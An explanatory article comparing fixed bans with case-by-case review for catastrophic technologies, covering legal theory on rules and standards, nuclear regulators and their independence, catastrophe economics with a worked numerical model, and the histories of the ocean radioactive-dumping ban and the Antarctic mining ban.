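# Fixed bans or case-by-case review for catastrophic technologies, and how regulators lose their powers gradually

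## What are fixed bans and case-by-case review, and who applies them?

Governments control technologies that could kill very many people in two main ways. A fixed ban, which lawyers also call a bright-line prohibition, forbids a defined activity whatever the circumstances. Under case-by-case review, an authority weighs the risks and benefits of each proposal before allowing or refusing it. Governments use both approaches to control weapons, radioactive waste and research on dangerous organisms, and they now face the same choice over advanced AI.

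A landlord's pet policy can be a fixed ban or a case-by-case review. One landlord writes "no dogs" into every lease. Another writes "pets with my consent" and, when a tenant asks, wants to know the animal's breed and size and whether anyone is home during the day. The ban is quick to apply, and a caretaker can enforce it by looking. But it keeps out a quiet old spaniel and allows a noisy parrot. Lawyers call such a rule over-inclusive because it forbids some harmless things, and under-inclusive because it misses some harmful ones. The second landlord can judge each animal on its merits, but he has to investigate, he may be tired or easily charmed, and his tenants can't know the answer until they ask.

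Legal theorists have a related pair of terms. A rule settles in advance what people may do; a standard, such as "reasonable care", gets its content when someone applies it. The legal economist Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrates the pair with water pollution. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after the release, which substances those are. Timing is the whole of the difference on this definition, and it is a difference of degree: if everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study, the open-ended standard works almost like a list. Nor does a rule have to be crude. Tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if someone simply asked it what was safe.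 (What each form costs to write, to follow and to apply is the subject of an earlier article, Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).)

In Kaplow's example, a polluter learns what the law meant only after the spill. With licences, an authority decides before the activity starts, and Kaplow concedes that the contrast between early and late decisions may then vanish. The remaining difference is that a fixed ban decides a whole class of cases at once, while case-by-case review decides the same kind of question again each time it comes up.

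### What makes a technology catastrophic

For many hazards, a society can wait for the harm and then decide who should pay. That works when the victims are alive to receive compensation, the company has the money and somebody can repair the damage. In this comparison, a technology is catastrophic when a single failure or misuse could do very large harm that is hard to reverse, and there have been few accidents to learn from.

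A shortage of accidents makes claims about safety hard to test. Cars crash every day, so a road authority can change a speed limit and count the results. But when engineers, companies and critics in the United States argued in the late 1960s and early 1970s about reactors' emergency cooling systems, the soundness of pressure vessels and the probability of a major accident, they had little experience to test their claims against. Then, on March 28, 1979, about half of the core melted in one reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The debate moved "from the hypothetical to reality", in the words of *Our History*, an account by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial nuclear plants. There was no major release of dangerous radiation and no general evacuation. Even so, the accident showed that the NRC had been paying too little attention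 to some of the likelier ways for a plant to fail, and the agency afterwards put much greater emphasis on operator training, emergency planning and severe accidents that grow out of small equipment failures.

Case-by-case reviewers of catastrophic technologies get very little feedback on their decisions. Years without a disaster may mean that their judgement is good, or only that an unlikely event has not happened yet. Supporters of a fixed ban have a similar difficulty, because nobody can count the accidents that a ban prevented.

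### Between a ban and a review

Few real systems rely purely on fixed bans or purely on case-by-case review. They differ mainly in the burden of proof, meaning who must show that an activity is safe or dangerous to get the decision they want. The lease example can be extended to illustrate the main forms.

| Form | In a lease | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban | No dogs | Nobody argues about a single dog; a tenant who wants one must get the lease changed |
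| Ban with exemptions | No dogs except guide dogs | The tenant must show that the dog is a guide dog |
| Reverse list | Fish and caged birds only | A tenant who wants any other animal must get it added to the list |
| Licence with fixed limits | Dogs up to 10 kg, with a permit | The tenant must show that the dog is under the limit; after that, a landlord who still objects needs a reason |
| Review with a presumption of refusal | No pets unless the tenant satisfies the landlord | The tenant must show that the pet will be no trouble; doubt means no |
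| Review with a presumption of approval | Pets welcome unless the landlord finds a problem | The landlord must show that the pet will be trouble; doubt means yes |

An exemption is permission to do what a rule otherwise forbids. Some exemptions are written into the rule from the start, such as one for guide dogs in a ban on dogs. An authority grants others on request, which brings back case-by-case review. A ban is hard to tell from a lenient review if anyone can get an exemption, and a review that no applicant ever passes has the effect of a ban. A reverse list forbids everything except what it names. Licences with fixed limits are common in radiation protection. For decades, US rules set a numerical legal maximum dose and also required plants to keep doses below it "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which is a standard that requires judgment.

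The treaties on dumping waste at sea contain most of these forms at once. The London Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, sorts waste by hazard. States must forbid the dumping of anything on its "black list". Material on its "grey list" needs a special permit from a national authority, under strict control, and everything else needs only a general permit. The London Protocol, a stricter successor agreed in 1996 and in force since 2006, requires states to forbid all dumping except of wastes on a "reverse list". According to *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*, published by the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, 87 states belong to the Convention and 56 to the Protocol.

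The Convention and the Protocol differ in who has to act when nobody has studied a waste. Under the Convention, the waste falls into the "everything else" category and can be dumped at sea with a general permit, so anyone who thinks it is dangerous has to get it added to one of the lists. Under the Protocol, it cannot be dumped at sea until someone gets it added to the reverse list.

The opening words of a rule are a poor guide to how strict it is. Article IV of the Convention, in the text kept online by NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, also begins with a general prohibition, requiring states to forbid dumping "except as otherwise specified". The exceptions allow dumping of anything not on the black list, provided the dumper has a permit. The two treaties would look equally strict from their first lines alone.

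The Protocol is not a pure ban either. Wastes on the reverse list can be considered for dumping, but a national authority must still assess them before anything goes overboard. New members that meet certain conditions may phase in compliance over five years, which amounts to a temporary exemption. The list can also change. IMO's *London Convention and London Protocol* (2024) records that the parties removed sewage sludge from it in October 2022. Governments can lengthen the list as well as shorten it, so even a strict reverse list depends on those who can amend it.

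A presumption in a case-by-case review has a similar effect to a list. For certain goods and destinations, US export officials consider license applications under a "presumption of denial". The applicant may still get a license, but will be refused if the evidence has gaps. The amount of evidence required can also vary, so an authority can leave the burden of proof on the applicant while requiring less and less evidence.

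### The powers a regulator needs

Case-by-case review and fixed bans both need an authority to apply them. Even under a ban, somebody has to decide what the banned activity includes, look for violations and punish them. The powers involved are much the same across industries, and nuclear law defines them more fully than the law in most other fields does.

A regulator needs the power to write rules. The US Atomic Energy Act, as summarised in the NRC's *Governing Legislation*, lets the NRC set whatever standards for civilian nuclear materials and facilities it considers necessary or desirable to protect health and safety. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies, including the NRC, to give affected people adequate notice of a proposed rule and a chance to comment on it, a procedure known as notice and comment. A regulator also needs the power to license, meaning that nobody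 may start without its permission. The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence for civilian uses of nuclear materials and facilities.

A licence holder promises to act in certain ways, and regulators use inspections to check that it does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets nuclear safety standards, requires national regulators to carry out both planned inspections and inspections in response to events, some of them unannounced. The requirements quoted in the IAEA's *Regulatory framework* also tie the depth of review and inspection to the size of the radiation risk, which the IAEA calls a graded approach. A regulator may therefore inspect a hospital's X-ray machine less thoroughly than a reactor. This approach depends on someone judging the size of each risk, and a low estimate leads to a lighter inspection.

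Inspectors see only part of what goes on in a plant, so a regulator also needs the power to obtain information. Under the 1974 US statute that created the NRC, summarised in ELR's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a director or responsible officer who learns of a violation, or of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, must notify the NRC. Those who knowingly fail to do so face a civil penalty. A later amendment protects employees who raise safety concerns. The regulator then needs the power to enforce its rules by fining violators, ordering them to fix faults or, in the worst case, revoking their licences.

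Last, a regulator needs to make decisions without political orders. Whether it can depends on who appoints its leaders, who can dismiss them and on what grounds, and whether anyone outside can delay its rules.

A regulator can lose any one of these powers while keeping the others. A regulator with excellent rules but no inspectors knows only what companies choose to report. One with inspectors but no penalties can document a problem for years without being able to force a company to fix it. Even a regulator with all of these may avoid an unwelcome decision if its chair could lose the job over it. A regulator can also keep all its powers but have less to regulate. The NRC, for instance, may hand its authority over some nuclear materials to a state that shows its own programme is adequate and compatible, although the NRC always keeps authority over power plants. Some of these transfers are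 sensible. But because each change affects only one power and the agency keeps its name, its total power can fall a long way before the public notices. This process is usually called regulatory erosion, a loss of powers, independence, staff or standards through steps that each look small.

### The main nuclear regulators

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress set up in 1946, was the first American regulator of nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible and told the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. The agency tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. By the 1960s a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too weak. When Congress decided to abolish the AEC in 1974, supporters and opponents of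 nuclear power agreed that different bodies should handle promotion and regulation. This account comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator, which has an interest in presenting the split as a solution, but the 1974 statute confirms the division of duties.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and two new agencies opened on January 19, 1975. One was the NRC. The other, the Energy Research and Development Administration, was merged into the new Department of Energy (DOE) on October 1, 1977, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history by the NRC's and DOE's own historians. The DOE inherited nuclear weapons and the promotion of nuclear power, while the NRC got the regulatory work, except for defence nuclear facilities. The DOE also authorises certain reactors under its own internal orders,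 so whether a reactor has an outside regulator depends on which agency is responsible for it.

Japan kept the promotion and regulation of nuclear energy together for much longer than the United States. Before 2012 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated the industry from inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear energy. A Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office oversaw the agency and formulated safety policy, and Japan's own Atomic Energy Commission, also in the Cabinet Office, handled nuclear power and research policy. *New Japanese regulator takes over*, from the industry news service World Nuclear News, describes this structure and the conflict of interest that people saw in it. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the Japanese parliament, the Diet, replaced the arrangement with a single Nuclear Regulation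 Authority, attached to the Ministry of the Environment. One purpose of the founding law, in the English version from the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), is to end the problems of having one organisation both promote and regulate nuclear energy. The United States had acted on the same reasoning in 1974.

The same law includes rules to protect the authority's independence. The prime minister appoints the chairman and four commissioners to five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Nobody who works for a nuclear operator may serve. The prime minister can dismiss a commissioner for incapacity or misconduct only after hearing the authority's opinion and obtaining the consent of both houses.

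American commissioners used to have a comparable protection on paper, because a president could remove one only for cause, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down that protection by six votes to three for the Federal Trade Commission and, by extension, for other independent agencies. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the NRC among them. The NRC kept its rules, licensing authority and inspectors, but its leaders now serve at the president's pleasure. Experts disagree about how much will change in practice. Some of those cited in Los Angeles Times' *For crucial federal agencies, the veneer of independence is stripped away* (2026) point out that many agency boards must still, by law, have a political balance. The National Law Review notes that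 the Court left open whether those laws will survive the ruling.

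## When does a fixed ban protect better than review?

Most economic analysis of this choice starts from the cost of running the law. In a 1992 article, Kaplow points out that rules and standards cost money at different times. A rule typically costs more to create, because lawmakers must study an activity and decide in advance what to permit. A standard such as "reasonable care" takes one line to write, but people have to work out what it requires before they act, and a court has to work it out again when it judges what they did.

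The number of cases therefore matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a detailed rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard and saves $200,000 per case. The rule recovers its extra cost at the fiftieth case, which would take a century at five cases a decade. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes the costs of rules as front-loaded and those of standards as back-loaded. He adds that standards do better when cases vary a lot, because lawmakers would need many rules to replace one standard. Standards also do better when the right answer changes over time. A safety device may be too expensive to be worth fitting one year but worth fitting the next. Lawmakers would have to amend a rule that excused manufacturers for leaving it out, but they could leave alone a standard that required "cost-justified" precautions.

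Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can look up a rule more cheaply than they can predict a standard. The law professor Eric Posner works through the cases in Kaplow's model in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*. If nobody learns the law, the lawmaker only has to compare the one-off cost of writing a rule with the expected total cost of judging accidents. If everybody takes legal advice, the lawmaker must also count legal fees. If people would look up a rule but wouldn't pay for a forecast of what a court might decide, the rule changes what they do, and the lawmaker must also count the accidents it prevents.

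In choosing between rules and standards for catastrophic technologies, the number of accidents prevented matters far more than anything else. Standards would save millions of dollars in administration, because proposals are few and varied, the technology changes, and courts would have hardly any accidents to judge. But the harm from accidents could come to trillions, and a court that applies a standard after the event prevents few of them. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, explain that a firm that had caused massive harm would be "judgment proof", or unable to pay, so the threat of damages does not make it careful enough.

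Society therefore has to control these technologies before anyone uses them, with a ban or a licence. Kaplow's point about frequency still applies, since a licensing authority pays for a new inquiry with every application. But this expense is small compared with the losses at stake, so how often the inquiries go wrong matters more.

Posner doubts that lawmakers can make such comparisons. They would need to know the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, and the chance of an accident when citizens are informed and when they aren't. He argues that a legislature whose hearings were thorough enough to supply those figures would also have learned what the rule ought to say, and could enact it. He thinks legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier law. He accepts that models can still help people notice things that deserve attention. Attempts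 to quantify a catastrophe are useful only in the same limited way.

### What companies know and regulators do not

Kotowski and colleagues drop Kaplow's assumption that everyone knows what precautions cost. In their main example, a regulator wants banks to hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, because a safer bank makes the whole system safer. Each bank knows what holding more capital would cost it, but the regulator has only an estimate of how costs vary across banks and must set one requirement for all of them.

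A regulator that writes a rule relies on its estimate of p, the share of banks with low costs of care. Suppose one bank's care is worth σ to everyone else and costs a low-cost bank c₁ and a high-cost bank c₂, with σ between the two. Care is then worth having only from low-cost banks. Requiring it from every bank brings an average gain of p(σ − c₁) − (1 − p)(c₂ − σ), which is positive when p is greater than (c₂ − σ)/(c₂ − c₁). With a benefit of 10 and costs of 4 and 16, the rule is worthwhile if more than half the banks have low costs. If the regulator misjudges p, it can set the wrong requirement for the whole industry.

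Under a standard, the regulator tells banks to take due care, watches what they do and only then sets the requirement. Banks that guessed too low must pay extra to adjust, and those that guessed too high have wasted money, but the regulator learns something about the banks' costs from their behaviour. This information is worth more when the regulator was more uncertain to begin with. It is fairly reliable when there are many small banks, because no single bank can shift the requirement.

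A single large bank can exploit a regulator that weighs costs against benefits by holding little capital at first and waiting. Suppose sufficient capital would cost the bank 4 at the start but 12 later, and would bring a benefit of 10. Once the bank has waited, the cost exceeds the benefit, so the regulator gives up, as the bank expected. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that such a regulator does better to move first and announce a rule.

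The same can happen under case-by-case review when a company may spend heavily before the authority decides. A company that has prepared a site, ordered parts and hired staff can truthfully tell the reviewer that changing the design would now cost more than the change is worth. This is a serious problem for review because catastrophic technologies often have a few large developers. Kotowski and colleagues also suggest that banks expecting a ban on some activity will avoid it, which makes the ban more likely. If so, an activity that companies have rushed into should be harder to forbid.

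Their model is a limited guide to catastrophes. They assume perfect enforcement and a regulator who knows the size of the outside benefit, so that only the companies' costs are hidden. With a catastrophic technology, the main unknown is the danger. The applicant may well understand that danger better than the reviewer does, and a company that gains by hiding its costs can presumably also gain by hiding its doubts about safety.

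### When the loss could be enormous

The usual way to weigh an unlikely disaster is to multiply its probability by the damage, which gives the expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 trillion has an expected loss of $10 million. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) that governments should take special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians delay when the costs of precaution come now and the benefits much later. And risk, where somebody can estimate the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where nobody can.

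Prompt and careful cost-benefit analysis would correct neglect and delay, but uncertainty is harder to deal with, because regulators can't calculate expected damage without a probability. In a companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes that regulators who face irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as a traveller pays a small fee to hold a fare while she finds out whether she can go. A temporary ban can work this way. The reasoning supports a ban that the authorities can lift, and it depends on new information arriving in the meantime. If the ban also stops the research that would produce that information, waiting won't help regulators decide.

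In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong version of the principle, which requires regulation even where nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He calls it "literally paralyzing" because inaction also carries risks, so the principle would forbid it too. But in *Paralyzing Principle* he accepts that spending money to avert a small chance of complete disaster makes sense as a kind of "regulatory insurance". Either a ban or a strict licence can provide this insurance, so his argument does not show which to choose.

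Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that, for global warming, the missing probabilities can outweigh everything else in the calculation. They lie in the "tail" of the range of possible losses, which contains the unlikely and very bad outcomes. A tail is thin if the probability drops quickly as the losses grow, and fat if it drops slowly. Because extreme events are rare, we know too little to put narrow limits on the damage, and this uncertainty makes the tail fatter. Economists normally give distant losses less weight than present ones, but Weitzman found that a fat tail can readily outweigh that discount. He also derived what he called the dismal theorem, which holds that under certain conditions, with no upper limit on what people stand to lose, the expected loss becomes infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis stops working.

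Suppose, for example, that a failure always costs at least $1 billion and that larger losses are progressively less likely.

| How fast the chance shrinks as the loss grows | Average loss, no ceiling | Average loss, ceiling of $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredfold for every tenfold rise in the loss | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Tenfold for every tenfold rise | Infinite | $15 billion |
| About threefold for every tenfold rise | Infinite | $2 trillion |

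If a loss ten times as large is exactly one-tenth as likely, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add about $2.3 billion to the average loss. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add the same amount, as does each further tenfold step, so the average keeps rising unless something caps the loss. A regulator with a few decades of experience and no disasters has almost no way to tell which row of the table applies to its own technology.

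William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose their probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. A ceiling on the loss is enough to remove the infinity in the table, and many hazards have one. The contamination of a valley, for example, is a terrible but limited loss. Nordhaus acknowledged, in a passage quoted on the economics blog The Old Canard (2014), that the data often "speak softly or not at all" about the likelihood of extreme events. The table is consistent with both men's positions, since the ceiling makes the average loss finite, but that average still varies a thousandfold with an assumption that nobody can check.

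Weitzman's argument is a reason to spend more on avoiding catastrophe, by whatever method works best. To choose between a ban and case-by-case review, a government also has to ask how many dangerous projects each would let through.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an authority receives 200 applications, 4 of which are dangerous, but nobody knows which. Its reviewers catch 90% of dangerous applications. If they judge each one independently, they have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of catching all four, which leaves a 34% chance of approving at least one. If they catch only 70%, the chance of approving at least one rises to 76%.

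A ban has its own leaks, because some people will go ahead anyway. It also blocks the 196 safe projects. Let D be the number of dangerous applications, d the share of them that review catches, and e the share that people carry out in spite of a ban. Under review, D(1 − d) dangerous projects go ahead. Under a ban, De of them do. The ban therefore prevents D(1 − d − e) dangerous projects that review would have let through. If each has a chance h of causing a catastrophe that costs L, and each of the G safe projects would have brought a benefit b, the ban is better when

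D(1 − d − e)hL > Gb.

Suppose each safe project is worth $50 million, so the ban gives up $9.8 billion in benefits, and 5% of dangerous projects go ahead despite the ban. If review catches 90% of dangerous projects, the ban prevents an average of 0.2 more than review does, so hL must exceed $49 billion for the ban to be worth its cost. A 1% chance of losing more than $4.9 trillion would meet that threshold. If review catches 70%, the ban prevents an average of one more, and hL must exceed $9.8 billion.

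The quality of review and the rate of evasion both matter a great deal. Let d be the share of dangerous projects that review catches and e the share that go ahead illegally under a ban. If d and e add up to 1 or more, review lets through no more dangerous projects than the ban does, so the ban isn't justified however large the potential loss. If review catches 90% of dangerous projects, this happens once 10% go ahead despite the ban.

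Small changes to the example move the threshold a long way:

| Version of the example | hL at which a ban wins, if review catches 90% | If review catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $49 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Nobody evades the ban | $24.5 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 5% of dangerous projects dodge review as well as the ban | $26 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Review wrongly refuses one safe project in five | $39 billion | $7.8 billion |
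| Refused applicants may try three times | $11 billion | $4.0 billion |
| The ban covers only 20 applications, 3 of them dangerous | $5.7 billion | $1.1 billion |

An authority rarely knows its own catch rate. If it thinks 70% and 90% are equally likely, it should use the average, 80%, which puts the threshold at about $16 billion. This is much closer to the threshold for 70% than to the one for 90%, so an authority unsure of its reviewers should be readier to accept a ban than the midpoint of the two thresholds would suggest.

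### Where the assumptions fail

The 34% figure depends on reviewers making independent mistakes. Real reviewers share training, computer models and blind spots, so if they miss one dangerous project they may well miss others like it. In the extreme case, they either catch all four or miss all four. The chance of approving at least one then falls from 34% to 10%, but the chance of approving all four rises from 0.01% to 10%. The average number approved is 0.4 in both cases, so the formula gives the same answer as long as four disasters are four times as bad as one. If several at once would overwhelm hospitals and emergency services, shared errors make review worse than the formula suggests. If a single disaster would destroy everything, shared errors make review a little better than the formula suggests.

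Precedent can lead reviewers to make the same error even when they think for themselves. Korobkin describes how a standard requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments becomes a rule once a court treats an earlier ruling on heating as settling the matter. If licensing officials treat their first approval of a design as settling whether it is safe, they will repeat any mistake in that approval each time they approve another copy.

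The opposite happens with repeated attempts. A refused applicant can often revise the paperwork and apply again, and independent judgements then weaken protection. If each review has a 90% chance of stopping a dangerous project, the chance of stopping it three times in a row is 73%. Reviewers who consistently recognise the same flaw would do better here, as would an authority that kept good records of what it had refused and why.

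Evasion is hard to measure, and it depends on both what the ban covers and what people believe about enforcement. Inspectors can find a power station much more easily than an experiment in an ordinary laboratory. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) studies states that lack the resources to enforce all their laws. When nobody enforces a clear rule, people can tell fairly easily that the state is weak, and they can break the rule to some extent without being punished. They are less sure what it means when nobody enforces a standard, so some comply just in case. If this result carries over to licensing, e may be higher under a ban that a government cannot police than under a vague duty of care from the same government.

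The formula also covers only one batch of applications, while reviewers may improve with practice. Suppose that hL is $20 billion, and that handling one batch would raise the reviewers' catch rate from 70% to 90%, while a permanent ban would leave it at 70%. A ban would be better by $10.2 billion on the first batch, but review would be better by $5.8 billion on each later batch, so review would be ahead overall after two more batches.

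Reviewers may not improve with practice, since they get so little feedback and experience may only make them more confident. The argument that they will learn is strong where a technology produces plenty of near misses, tests and small failures to learn from. But if it fails rarely and all at once, a catastrophe could happen before reviewers have learned much.

### The best grounds for each

A ban has its strongest case where reviewers cannot tell dangerous projects from safe ones, because an inspector enforcing it needs only to recognise the forbidden activity. The applicant's private knowledge, sunk costs and lawyers therefore matter much less. A ban also settles the whole class of projects, whereas a refusal under review is one official's judgement, which the next may reverse. This is the usual answer to the slippery slope, the worry that each small permission makes the next one easier.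 Many objections to bans are objections to broad ones. In the last row of the table, the drafters managed to limit the ban to 20 applications that included three of the four dangerous ones. The benefits lost fell from $9.8 billion to $850 million, and the catastrophic loss needed to justify the ban fell to about one-ninth of its earlier level. Review could still deal with the other 180 applications.

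Drafters may know too little to identify the dangerous class, or science may advance after they write the rule, as it did with the Delaney clause, a US ban on cancer-causing food additives. A project that falls just outside a ban's wording may get no scrutiny.

The safe projects that a ban would block are an even stronger argument for review. The formula counts their benefits in ordinary money, which hardly matters when L is large enough. But some safe projects reduce the chance of another catastrophe, as a vaccine reduces the chance of a pandemic. Suppose each safe project lowers the probability of an equally large disaster by some small amount q. The ban then gives up benefits worth G(b + qL), so L appears on both sides of the comparison. As L grows, b becomes negligible, and the ban is better only when D(1 − d − e)h is greater than Gq. If each dangerous project has a 5% chance of catastrophe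 and review catches 90% of them, review is better when each safe project cuts the chance of the other disaster by more than about one in 20,000. If review catches 70%, the figure is about one in 4,000.

Making L larger, or even infinite, does not change those two figures. Sunstein's complaint that there are risks on every side applies here, and Weitzman's fat tails cannot settle whether to ban, because they may belong to the disaster that the blocked projects would have prevented. Someone who proposes a ban on catastrophic grounds therefore has to show that the forbidden work does little to protect anyone. That is easy to show for dumping waste at sea, but for research on dangerous organisms it is the main point the two sides dispute.

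## How have fixed bans worked where they were tried?

Four fixed bans have existed long enough to have a record: those on dumping radioactive waste at sea, mining in Antarctica, chemical weapons, and cancer-causing food additives in the United States. The hazards differ greatly in size. A food dye would not kill millions of people, but the additive ban leaves officials almost no discretion, so it shows the strengths and faults of a strict ban more clearly than the other three.

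### Radioactive waste at sea

The United States began dumping radioactive waste in the Pacific in 1946, about 80 km off the coast of California. Over the next 48 years, 13 countries put roughly 140 petabecquerels of radioactivity into the oceans, according to Sjoblom and Linsley (1994), in *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes*. (A becquerel is one atomic decay per second, and a petabecquerel is a million billion of them.)

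Before the London Convention, each government decided for itself what to dump at sea. The Convention put high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, on its black list and had the IAEA define it. Low- and intermediate-level waste went on the grey list, so national authorities could still permit its dumping. The IAEA advised those authorities on choosing a site, assessing the environmental effects and keeping records.

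Dumping kept growing under the permits. At the main site in the northeast Atlantic, which eight European countries used, the radioactivity dumped each year rose from very little in 1950 to a peak of 5 to 7 petabecquerels in the early 1980s. Britain dumped most of it. Each country issued the permits for its own waste, although from 1977 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, coordinated its members' dumping.

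Smaller countries that did no dumping pressed for tighter limits. In 1983 the Convention's members voted for a voluntary moratorium on dumping any radioactive waste while independent experts reviewed the practice. The experts concluded in 1985 that there were "no scientific or technical grounds" for treating dumping at sea differently from other ways of disposing of the waste. The members agreed that the experts had proved neither that dumping was dangerous nor that it was harmless. The outcome therefore depended on whether the countries that wanted to dump had to prove it was safe or their opponents had to prove it was harmful.

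The members extended the moratorium, and in 1986 they set up a second panel to consider the political, legal, economic and social questions as well. The scientific conclusions in its 1993 report were so ambiguous that governments on both sides cited them. Sjoblom and Linsley write that the technical evidence the panel received over seven years did not indicate any significant radiological effect from properly conducted dumping of solid low-level waste. They worked for the IAEA, whose recommendations defined proper dumping, but the 1985 experts had reached much the same view. The governments that later banned dumping did so without a finding that it had done harm.

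The Soviet Union, however, joined the Convention in 1976 and went on dumping waste of all three levels in the Arctic and the northwest Pacific. It did so without telling the other members, outside the zones that the IAEA had approved and in shallower water than the IAEA recommended. About two-thirds of the radioactivity that countries have reported dumping comes from six Soviet submarine reactors and part of an icebreaker's reactor, which lie with damaged fuel in the Kara Sea, north of Russia. Most of the high-level waste went into the sea before 1972, but in 1981, when such waste had been on the black list for years, the Soviet Union sank a submarine with two fuelled reactors. The state with the most dangerous waste thus ignored both the ban and the permit system, and under both, other governments relied on what it chose to report.

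In October 1993 Greenpeace caught Russia discharging 237,000 gallons (about 900,000 litres) of low-level liquid waste into the Sea of Japan. The next month the Convention's members voted to make the ban on dumping radioactive waste permanent. The Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans* reports that 37 countries voted in favour and none against, while Britain, France, Russia, China and Belgium abstained. Each member had 100 days to opt out. Russia's environment minister told the meeting that his country might need "one or two dumpings" more until it had built storage on land, and delegates called on other governments to help pay for the storage. When the new rule took effect on February 20, 1994, Russia declared that it did not accept the ban, so the old black and grey lists continued to bind Russia.

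The members no longer had to judge the risk of each shipment, but they had to decide what counted as radioactive, because almost everything contains traces of radioactivity. Dredged mud and sewage sludge can carry material from hospitals or coastal nuclear plants. The IAEA's main task under the Convention therefore changed from advising on permits to setting the level, in becquerels per kilogram, below which a material counts as non-radioactive. This also takes scientific judgment, but the experts make that judgment once for all shipments, with no single applicant waiting for the answer.

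The ban also depends on a narrow definition of "dumping", which covers only disposal from ships, aircraft, platforms and similar structures. A nuclear plant may still discharge liquid waste into the sea through a pipe, and in 1994 the main international document on such discharges was a set of nonbinding guidelines. Banning one disposal route does not eliminate the waste, so its owner still has to put it somewhere.

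The London Protocol of 1996 went further with its reverse list, which originally had seven entries, including dredged material, fish waste and old ships. The parties later added an eighth, carbon dioxide from capture plants, so that operators could store it in rock under the seabed. They had a strong reason, since storage might reduce the danger from rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and IMO describes the change as part of the response to that rise. They made the change openly, by amending the list, and each project still needs a permit, though opponents of exemptions might see it as a first step toward weakening the ban. Radioactive waste is still not on the list.

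### Mining in Antarctica

In June 1988, after years of negotiation, the countries that manage Antarctica under a 1959 treaty agreed on a system for reviewing proposals to mine there. On paper, the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities set a strong presumption of refusal. *New Trends in the Protection of the Antarctic Environment* (1992) reproduces its conditions. Nobody could start an activity until the authorities had enough information to judge its effects. The authorities also had to find that it would not significantly harm air or water quality, wildlife populations or the climate, that safe technology existed, and that someone could monitor the site and respond effectively to an accident. They had to take account of the cumulative effect of all mining projects.

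Nineteen states signed the convention and none ratified it. Supporters had argued that without agreed rules there would be an unregulated rush for Antarctica's resources. Environmental groups replied that the convention would let oil companies begin test drilling on the continental shelf and would ruin the continent. In *Antarctica*, the lawyer Deihl (1991) sided with the environmental groups and concluded that a permanent ban would protect the continent best.

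The policy changed quickly. In February 1989 an Argentine ship, the *Bahia Paraiso*, ran aground off an Antarctic island. In May Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced that Australia would not sign the convention and would seek a ban on mining. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him in August, and they called mining incompatible with protecting the Antarctic environment. By December 1990 only Japan still supported the convention in its original form. Negotiators then wrote its replacement, the Madrid Protocol, in less than a year and adopted it on October 4, 1991.

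Article 7 of the Protocol replaces the convention's conditions with a ban: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited". Governments banned this activity because they considered it incompatible with Antarctica, and kept case-by-case review for everything else people do there. Anyone planning one of these other activities must first assess its environmental impact, and proposals with more serious impacts go to an international committee for comment.

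The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, although many people believe it expires in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) traces the mistake to a clause on reviewing the Protocol. Until 2048, lifting the ban requires the agreement of every Consultative Party, meaning every country with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty. After that, any of them can call a review conference. A majority of the Parties would have to adopt the change, including three-quarters of the 26 that had a vote in 1991. Three-quarters of the Parties would then have to ratify it, including all of those 26, so any one of the 26 could still block it. The Australian Antarctic Program adds that the ban cannot be lifted unless a binding legal system for controlling mining is already in force, so countries that wanted to mine would first have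 to agree on something like the convention they abandoned in 1989.

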